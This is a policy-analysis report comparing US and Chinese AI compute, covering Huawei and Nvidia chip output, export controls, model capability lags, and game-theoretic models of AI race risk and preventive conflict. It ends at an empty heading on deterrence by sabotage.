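Epoch AI projects that Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese-made HBM. The calculation starts from the number of wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM each month, which the research firm SemiAnalysis expects to grow from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI then assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

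Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total compute is its lead in usable HBM multiplied by its lead in compute per gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028, its HBM lead shrinks to 11 times, but its lead per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so it still has about 100 times as much compute. Chinese memory production could therefore grow greatly without bringing Huawei much closer to Nvidia.

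The 1 percent projection covers only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM. It excludes chips with smuggled memory and the half of Huawei's 2026 chips that use slower memory, which Chinese factories can probably supply. Adding the chips with slower memory to those with Chinese HBM, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 500,000 H100e, or 2 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more chips with the slower memory, but a severe shortage could change that. The projected gap is also smaller for inference. Measured by memory bandwidth, the share for Huawei chips with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

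Huawei could make many more AI chips if it smuggled in much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers it implausible. It estimates that smuggled HBM in 2026 is enough for only 80,000 chips, and this estimate is speculative because it is based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

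Importing finished chips would narrow the gap faster. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The comparison still holds with Epoch AI's newer figures, by which three million H100e is more than three times Huawei's 2026 output and about three times its projected 2028 output using Chinese HBM. Four companies splitting the chips evenly would each have had 750,000, enough for a data center nearly three times as large as any then running. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 sales could cut the American advantage in chips made during 2026 to between 6.7:1 and 1.2:1, depending on how many China bought and how widely developers adopted 4-bit arithmetic.

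Neither scenario happened, because Beijing refused most of the chips. Grunewald, one of the authors of the CNAS smuggling estimate, had made a more cautious forecast early in the year. He expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300e in 2026, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60 percent would be legally imported H200s and 25 percent Huawei chips, with the rest smuggled or made abroad through intermediaries. In H100e, the forecast compares with later evidence as follows:

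| Source of chips in 2026 | Grunewald's forecast (H100e) | Later evidence (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200 imports | 480,000 | Tens of thousands known on the mainland, perhaps 600,000 in Hong Kong |
| Huawei production | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled or made abroad | 120,000 | No estimate for 2026 |
| Total | 800,000 | Probably 900,000 or more |

His forecast of the total looks fairly accurate and is well within his range, but he got the mix of sources wrong. Far fewer H200s arrived than he expected, and Huawei produced about four times as much computing power as he expected. He had reasoned that a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei. It did, but Huawei partly got around the shortage by using slower memory in half its chips.

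Other forecasters have also underestimated Chinese chip production. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's deliberately aggressive scenario had Huawei alone making 800,000, twice the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now thinks that Huawei did make about that many. IFP expected Chinese production to reach 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026, while Epoch AI puts Huawei's production at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's.

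Given that record, current forecasts of Chinese output may also be too low, but they would have to be very wrong for the gap to stop widening. Even if Huawei's 2026 output were twice the forecast, Nvidia would still be ahead by 13 to 1, a wider gap than the present one in installed compute. Some of the past surprises also came from foreign dies and memory that Huawei cannot count on getting again. The gap in rated compute will therefore probably widen through 2028 unless China starts importing chips in large numbers.

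The outlook for 2030 is less certain. In an optimistic case, China expands its HBM production 18-fold from the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026, but only about a seventh of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Do the controls backfire?

Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, argued for years that the controls were helping China build a rival industry. In 2025 he said that China was "right behind us." In April 2026 he told an interviewer that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country," as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but there is evidence for it.

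Before the export controls, Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese products will take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market this year. A captive market gives Huawei revenue to invest and improves CANN, its software for Ascend chips, because developers who must use the chips find and report faults. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could make Huawei's chips improve faster than their specifications suggest, though the process is only beginning.

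Supporters of this view also point to Huawei's large systems. The 384 chips in a CloudMatrix total about 290 H100e, compared with about 180 for Nvidia's rack of 72 B300s. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, should connect up to 8,192 chips.

Connecting that many chips can slow communication between them. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei can't provide this for thousands of chips, so it builds the SuperPoD in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod, and eight pods in the whole system. Data going from one end to the other passes through shared links that may be congested. The design works best if programmers can keep most communication between nearby chips. It suits models that have many specialized parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, because spreading the experts over many chips reduces the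 work each chip does. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the system performs on other work.

Linking chips can compensate for weak chips within one cluster, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. If all 320,000 of this year's 950DTs went into SuperPoDs, they would fill 39, with a total of about 160,000 H100e, or roughly a ninth of Colossus 2. In McGuire's aggressive scenario, Huawei makes enough chips for about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 racks.

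His broader reply to Huang is that Huawei's weakness shows the controls are working. Demand for Huawei's chips already exceeds supply, so more customers cannot raise its output much until SMIC and CXMT can make more dies and memory. China's drive for self-reliance also began before the 2022 controls. In a 2017 plan, the government listed hardware among the country's weak points in AI, and large subsidies followed.

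China's actions in 2026 complicate both positions. Allowing H200 sales should have slowed China's chip industry if American sales were enough to do so, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. In July it reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. That explanation looks weaker now that China has restricted purchases of the better chips for most of a year.

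ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, offers a more convincing explanation. Many participants feared that buying the chips would make their industry dependent on a supplier that Washington could cut off at any time. The controls helped create that fear, so Huang is partly right about their effect. But removing the controls wouldn't necessarily end that fear, because Chinese buyers would still worry about the next change of policy.

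The argument is also much stronger against controls on chips than against controls on manufacturing equipment. Selling Nvidia chips takes customers away from Huawei, at least if Beijing allows it. Selling ASML's best machines to SMIC would remove the main reason that Huawei's dies are half as dense as Nvidia's. Memory is a harder case. Huawei used Samsung's HBM while it was available, and CXMT would have less reason to pursue its planned sixfold expansion in 2026 if Samsung could still sell freely.

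If export controls backfire by spurring China to make better chips, the effect will probably show up after 2030. Huawei plans to get around SMIC's limits by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, which should reach its AI chips in 2030. Export controls don't cover many of the bonding machines this requires, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of them, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But two-layer stacks of large dies are still very hard to make without defects, and Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, using denser dies. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030, even though it plans a sevenfold improvement in performance over two generations of chips.

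## What a compute lead buys in models, research speed and deployment

Huawei's chips may be about four years behind Nvidia's, but the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones. Stanford University's annual AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent between the two countries' top models in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure was already lower in March. The three sources use different scales, so their figures cannot be combined into a trend.

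### Why a small percentage can hide a large gap

Stanford's figure comes from a leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a vote. With ratings of about 1,500 at the top, 2.7 percent is about 40 points:

chance that users prefer the leader = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40 ÷ 400)) ≈ 56%

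The percentage gap means little because the zero on this scale is arbitrary. If every model had 1,000 more points, users would still prefer the leader 56 percent of the time, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent.

User votes also may not reveal a gap between models on hard tasks. Most people ask questions that both models answer well, so the vote may depend on tone or formatting. On a hard question, many users cannot tell which answer is right, and few will spend hours checking a large program.

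The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government, uses a method that makes this easier to see. It borrows a formula from exam scoring, in which the chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability θ minus the task's difficulty δ:

chance of solving = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had evaluated, and gave it an ability score of 800. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, 460 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about 14, which affects easy and hard tasks very differently:

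| DeepSeek V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.6% | 5 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 5% | 43% | 38 |

The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 99 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80 percent. Keeping a test private prevents developers from training on its questions. DeepSeek's V4 was roughly level with two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but with an eight-month-old American model on CAISI's own set.

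### The lag in months

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a percentage. Analysts usually measure it by finding how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, did this for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, using two indexes. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks with a formula similar to CAISI's. The other, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gave more weight to everyday coding and agent tasks.

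| Period | Estimate | Chinese lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI, average on its index | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| June 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| July 2026 | scaling01, Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July 2026 | scaling01, Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| November 2026 | Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang's estimate | 6 to 9 |

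The July figures explain why Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Harder tests the same month did not support this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On another test of 41 tasks, the best American models gained full control of the target program in about 20, and Kimi K3 in none.

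Measuring forward, from an American model's release to the date when Chinese models are projected to match it, also gives a longer lag. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected users in April, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach that model's estimated score 11 months later, in March 2027. Counting models that American companies have not released would make the lag longer still.

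The newest index reading is much worse for China. On December 8, 2026, no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). MiniMax-M4, the best Chinese model, scored 47, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap was 4 points in January, but part of the increase comes from changes to the index. Artificial Analysis now gives private questions 60 percent of the weight and complex agent tasks 55 percent (the categories overlap). But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. This recent growth is probably real, though a Chinese release could reverse some of it.

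### Heim's prediction

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, predicted in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that China would probably match American model capabilities that year. By his figures, the United States had 77 percent of the world's AI compute and China 12 percent, but he reasoned that a country needs only a fraction of its compute to train one excellent model. He argued that a shortage has less effect on the best model than on how many companies can compete, how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve.

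Chinese models still trailed the best American ones at the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese models scored about 145, compared with 147 for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The best American score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the nine-point gap amounts to almost eight months of progress. CAISI (2025) also found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model when it came out that November, was behind the leading American models. The near tie Stanford reported for March 2026 is the best evidence for Heim's view, but it comes from the kind of leaderboard most likely to miss the difference.

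The rest of Heim's argument has held up better. The compute ratio was about 6 to 1 by his count and is now about 11 to 1 by location, yet Chinese models are still only months behind. He also warned that export controls might have more effect as training clusters grew. The December index fits that warning, but one month's results are weak evidence.

### How ten times the compute becomes a lead of months

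Part of the explanation is that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls quickly. CNAS estimated that it falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. A developer with a tenth of its rival's training compute can therefore match the rival's current model once the cost has fallen tenfold:

log(10) ÷ log(4) ≈ 1.7 years, or 20 months

This is still nearly three times the average lag of seven months. At the same rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to a training compute gap of only about 2.2 to 1, so Chinese developers must be making up the remaining factor of four or five in some other way. The true factor may be higher, because part of the fall in cost comes from better chips, which China has trouble buying.

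Chinese developers could keep up with less compute by putting a larger share of it into their best model. Most of a developer's research compute goes into experiments rather than the final training run, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company that runs fewer experiments has more compute left for the final run. But the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute for experiments than for final training, so this probably explains only part of how Chinese developers keep up.

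Developers also differ in how well they use training compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, some of them speculative, xAI used about 120 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Grok 4 scored 2.4 points higher, which is equivalent to about two months of progress. GPT-5 scored higher than both with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

Copying an advance usually takes fewer resources than discovering it, because a follower can skip the experiments that failed. Ideas spread through published papers, researchers who change jobs, and the release of models that show something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers produced similar models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though the figure for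 o1 is a rough guess.

Copying can help only so much. A follower still has to work out the method and run its own training, which might take three months, and American developers can copy Chinese ideas too. Some methods also work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10 percent in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. If both countries adopted such a method, the one with more compute would gain more.

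Epoch AI doubts that ordinary copying could make up for a tenfold compute gap. It thinks distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold. That is roughly the remaining factor of four or five, so distillation and ordinary copying together could plausibly account for most of the gap. The estimate is rough and based on a few models and benchmarks.

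Another possible reason is that American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. This matters only if they use a larger share that way than Chinese companies do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative budget in which a developer uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent for customers. If a Chinese rival used 80 percent for research, an American developer with this budget and 10 times the total compute would still have 8 times the research compute.

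Both countries' computing power is divided among several companies, but the top five American developers still have about 10 times as much on average as the top five Chinese developers. Division probably weakens the American lead mainly through duplication, since five companies that keep their results secret will run many of the same experiments.

### From compute to research speed

More compute speeds up research, but less than proportionally. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, Parrack (2026) assumes that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that if their models are equally capable, the American developer's research might be about 1.9 times as fast.

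Suppose that research speed rises as a power of compute:

relative research speed = (compute ratio)^a

The exponent that turns 3.5 into 1.9 is then:

a = log(1.9) ÷ log(3.5) ≈ 0.51

Research speed grows almost exactly with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.87), so a developer would need four times as much compute to double its research speed and nine times as much to triple it. The returns diminish because many parallel experiments overlap, and because researchers often need one result before they can choose the next test.

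A constant lag can serve as a rough check on the exponent. If an American developer works 1.9 times as fast, a Chinese rival makes 1 ÷ 1.9, or 53 percent, as much progress on its own. To stay the same distance behind, it has to get the other 47 percent by copying or distillation. The table gives this share for several exponents, using Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 and the ratio of 10 to 1 between the top five developers.

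| Exponent | Relative speed at 3.5 to 1 | Share the follower must copy | Relative speed at 10 to 1 | Share the follower must copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 31% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 47% | 3.2 | 68% |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 58% | 5.0 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 3.5 | 71% | 10.0 | 90% |

An exponent of 1 looks too high at the larger ratio, since Chinese developers would have to copy nine-tenths of their progress, which is hard to believe of companies that publish original methods. But the lag alone is not enough to tell an exponent of 0.3 from one of 0.7, because nobody knows how much progress comes from copying.

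Two arguments support a higher exponent than Parrack's. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as limited by compute, not by the number of human or AI researchers. If that is right, more compute helps more than a square root implies. Compute is also becoming a source of research labor. According to Huxiu, the amount of work OpenAI's researchers get from AI agents each day rose from half a workday's worth to 5.7 workdays' worth. As agents take over more of the research, the developer that can run more of them should gain a larger advantage, although the agents may also have to wait for experiments to finish.

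Parrack also argues that an American developer could match its Chinese rival's research speed with a fraction of its own compute, which is part of his case for slowing frontier research. At equal capability, equal research compute gives equal speed whatever the exponent, so a developer with a 3.5-fold advantage needs only about 29 percent (1 ÷ 3.5) of its research compute to keep pace. The exponent determines how much faster it would be if it used more. With twice the Chinese rival's research compute, it would be 1.4 times as fast if the exponent is 0.5, but only 1.2 times as fast if it is 0.3.

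### Running more AI workers

The compute advantage would still matter if both countries had equally good models. Parrack estimates that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, meaning copies of a model doing tasks that people would otherwise do. The calculation is:

AI workers = compute used to run them ÷ compute per worker

If each AI worker needed one H100 equivalent (H100e), and the United States set aside 9 million H100e and China 1 million, the United States could run nine times as many workers. The number of workers grows in proportion to compute, not with its square root, because workers on separate tasks don't have to wait for each other. Heim made the same argument in 2025 with a ratio of about 10 to 1, and thought that use of AI throughout the economy might be a better measure of leadership than having the best model.

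The ratio could be lower in practice. The leading American developers are ahead by only about 6 to 1 in memory bandwidth, which often limits inference. Chinese companies could also narrow the gap by using models that need less compute per task, but the evidence is mixed. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. By December, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored higher (Huxiu). These prices are only a rough guide to the compute each model uses.

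Parrack calls a nine-to-one American lead "something of a floor" because China also needs compute for research. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China spends half its unit on research, it has 0.5 left for AI workers. An American developer could match that research with 0.5 units, leaving the United States 8.5 for AI workers, or 17 times as much as China. But the United States has several frontier developers. If four of them each matched the Chinese research effort, they would use two units, leaving seven, and the ratio would fall to 14 to 1.

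Nine times as many AI workers would probably not produce nine times as much value, because companies would give the first ones the most valuable work and people would have to check many of the results. The advantage could be much larger on hard tasks if American models stayed ahead in quality. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves 5 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 solves 43 percent, nine times as many attempts with GPT-5.5 would produce about 77 times as many successes.

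## The argument that a wider gap raises race pressure, tested in theory

If the United States can run nine times as many AI workers as China, it might feel safe enough to slow down, or it might frighten China into taking more risks. People who expect a wider gap to make the race worse rely on four premises:

1. The country behind fears that it will stay weaker for good, so it tries harder to catch up.
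2. It has substitutes for compute. It can steal or copy models, release its own openly, take fewer precautions or sabotage the leader.
3. The leader fears that its advantage will not last, so it hurries to use it.
4. These responses put powerful AI into more hands.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, comes closest to making the whole argument. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he criticizes American officials for denying China chips while assuming that dominance will go to whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most valuable work. He thinks this could lead either country to consider attacking the other's data centers. He thinks Beijing could also act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, if American companies seemed close to AGI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing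 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also trace an all-out race to the belief that the winner's advantage would be overwhelming and lasting.

There is good evidence that substitutes for compute exist. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's low costs to better memory management and synthetic data, and calls such workarounds "rational market responses" to the controls. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes open source as a "valuable lifeline" for Chinese developers, who can learn from a worldwide community when they cannot run as many experiments as American companies. DeepSeek's open release of R1 also gave developers everywhere a strong reasoning model, which shows how a shortage of chips might lead to proliferation. Triolo would not count this proliferation as a harm, since he wants all developers to publish their models'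 weights.

As an example of the leader's hurry, Triolo cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI, "even just a temporary one," and use it to achieve military superiority and make its adversaries accept its terms. Triolo sees the strategy Amodei recommended as a danger.

The opposite argument, that a wider gap lowers race pressure, rests on two premises. The first is that a leader far enough ahead can use some of its lead to improve safety without losing first place. The second is that a follower far enough behind gives up, because even reckless development would give it little chance of winning. Parrack's case for slowing frontier research depends on the first premise.

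### A race with known capabilities

The best-known formal model supports the opposite argument. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

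The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by reducing its own safety to just below s − D. Its expected payoff from winning that way is therefore almost s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as:

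(1 − e)s ≥ s − D

This rearranges to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and D/e

A wider gap makes this race safer because the second team could win only by taking so much risk that it would rather lose. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, or an 80 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, or a 20 percent chance. Once the lead reaches 0.5, the leader takes every precaution.

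D is not a compute ratio. It compares the lead with the total cost of taking every precaution. One way to apply it is to measure both in months:

D = lead in months ÷ months that full precautions would cost

With the average Chinese lag of seven months and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could take full precautions if they delayed it by up to 14 months. If they delayed it by 35 months, D would be 0.2 and the leader's safety only 0.4. More compute helps only if it lengthens the lead in months, and the growing compute gap has not clearly done that so far.

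D is also the lead over the second-best team in the world, which is usually another American company. So the American lead over China could double without giving the top developer any more room for caution. Adding teams makes the known-capabilities race riskier because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the average risk of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The model therefore suits a race between two governments better than one between a dozen companies, unless the American companies would mind losing to each other much less than losing to China. Armstrong and colleagues exclude that possibility by assuming the same enmity between every pair of teams.

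### Fear, luck and secrecy

Fear of lasting inferiority can reverse the result if enmity grows with the gap. Suppose the lead widens from 0.1 to 0.15, and this alarms the follower so much that enmity rises from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety then falls from 0.2 to 0.15. Safety falls only if enmity grows by a larger proportion than the lead does. At a lead of 0.4, even the maximum enmity leaves the leader's safety at 0.4, twice its starting level.

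Luck might seem to help the follower more. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model so that the higher score only makes victory more likely:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

Here exp is the exponential function, and m measures how decisive the race is. A state that leads by 0.4 in score wins 60 percent of the time if m is 1 and 98 percent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results converge to those of Armstrong and colleagues. A less decisive race gives the follower a better chance, but it also reduces what either side gains by cutting precautions, and the second effect is usually larger. In their simulations with known capabilities, the race is still most dangerous when the two states are level, so luck alone does not reverse the result.

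Secrecy changes more. Suppose each of two teams knows its own capability but not its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues show that a team then chooses:

safety = the smaller of 1 and c ÷ (1 + e)

At an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses 0.8. The formula does not include the actual gap between the teams. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk, so if the gap widens because the follower gets weaker, the follower becomes less careful. This does no harm in this version, because the stronger team always wins and only the winner's precautions count.

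It does matter if the loser can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues model overall safety as a weighted average of both states' precautions and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight increases. A state's precautions slow only itself, while both states share the benefit. When neither state knows either side's capabilities and enmity is 0.9, giving both states equal weight cuts the safety they choose to as little as 55 percent of its earlier level. This model probably describes AI better than a race with one winner does, because a developer that finishes second can still deploy its model or publish the weights.

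When rivals reveal their capabilities, they compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut precautions to get ahead if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy when the race is not very decisive, but that secrecy can be safer when it is. In one simulation with high enmity, the two are equally risky when m, which measures how decisive the race is, is about 6. At that value, a rival with a lead in score of 0.4 wins 92 percent of the time.

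### When the follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) makes the clearest case that a gap can be more dangerous than a close race. In its model, two states learn about a technology in three steps, and a state that reaches the third can use the technology without causing a disaster. Before that, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The follower can therefore gamble on an immature technology before the leader reaches the third step.

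A simplified calculation shows when it would. Suppose the follower is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses anyway. Winning instead of losing is worth e, and a disaster is worse than losing by 1 − e, so the expected gain is:

w × e − d × (1 − e)

This is positive whenever e is greater than d ÷ (w + d). With a 10 percent chance of disaster:

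| Follower's chance of winning | Enmity above which it gambles |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.91 |

A capable follower takes risks even at moderate enmity, while one with almost no hope of winning gives up unless it thinks losing is almost as bad as a disaster. If the follower catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version of the technology that it understands better, so the risk falls. Stafford and colleagues prove that, within certain ranges of the other inputs, a gap is riskier than a tie when enmity and the power of the follower's technology are both high enough. At lower values the tie is riskier, and at very low values neither state takes any risk.

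Stafford and colleagues' proof compares a gap of one step with a tie, not a gap that widens gradually. Their model also fixes the speed of research, so it can't be used to test whether a frightened follower tries harder. But it shows that widening the gap may not always move the risk in the same direction. Widening a small gap can frustrate a nearly level rival into gambling, and widening it further can make the gamble pointless. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice to widen or narrow gaps, and think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk.

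China looks more like the capable follower than the hopeless one, because it can still compete despite the compute gap. That might change if its models' lag behind American ones grew to several years, but the risk could rise before it fell.

Safer technology can also encourage the follower to gamble. If the follower has a 5 percent chance of winning and an enmity of 0.5, it does not deploy when the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If the leader shares a method that cuts that chance to 2 percent, the follower deploys, and the risk of disaster from its gamble rises from zero to 2 percent. Stafford and colleagues find the same effect in their full model, though further safety improvements eventually reduce the total risk.

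An agreement might prevent the gamble. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares others. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap is in a middle range. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate as AI advances and spreads, and finds that these could give rivals a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. In the simplified calculation, a higher chance of disaster likewise makes the follower less willing to gamble.

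### Preventive conflict

None of these models allows one side to attack the other, but the theory of preventive war does. In that theory, the risk of war depends on how fast power is shifting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that two states can fight even when both would prefer a deal, because the state gaining power cannot commit to honoring the deal later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts create this danger. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate the other at each step.

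Suppose the follower could now get 40 percent of whatever is in dispute, but only 10 percent after the leader builds much stronger AI. Suppose also that fighting would do the follower damage worth 20 percent of what is in dispute.

Fight now: 40 − 20 = 20

Wait: 10

The follower does better by fighting. Both sides would gain from a deal that gave the follower 30 percent permanently, but the leader could cut that share to 10 percent once it had the stronger AI, and the follower could not stop it. If the follower already had only 10 percent and expected to keep it, fighting would leave it worse off. A large, stable gap therefore gives no reason for preventive war, but a smaller gap that is about to widen can give one.

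By the same logic, a leader might hurry if the gap is narrowing, because the leader is then the one losing power. The two fears in the original argument therefore require different beliefs about the trend, with the follower expecting the gap to widen and the leader expecting it to shrink. If both expected the same steady trend, only one would have a motive to act early, but both could have it if the trend seemed likely to reverse. For example, China might fear the widening compute gap through 2028, while the United States worried about Chinese chipmakers recovering around 2030.

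A compute gap also matters here only if it turns into political or military power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that even AGI would not enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defense against one. The attacker could never fully test its plan, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, the follower has less to lose by waiting, and attacking a nuclear-armed leader remains extremely dangerous.

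Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack if it wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, therefore treats the risk as depending on several variables, not on AGI alone.

The loss might not be permanent either. In July 2026, RAND argued that countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they were even modestly better at managing its risks and recovering from accidents. A government that believed this would have less reason to race to finish first.

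### Deterrence by sabotage

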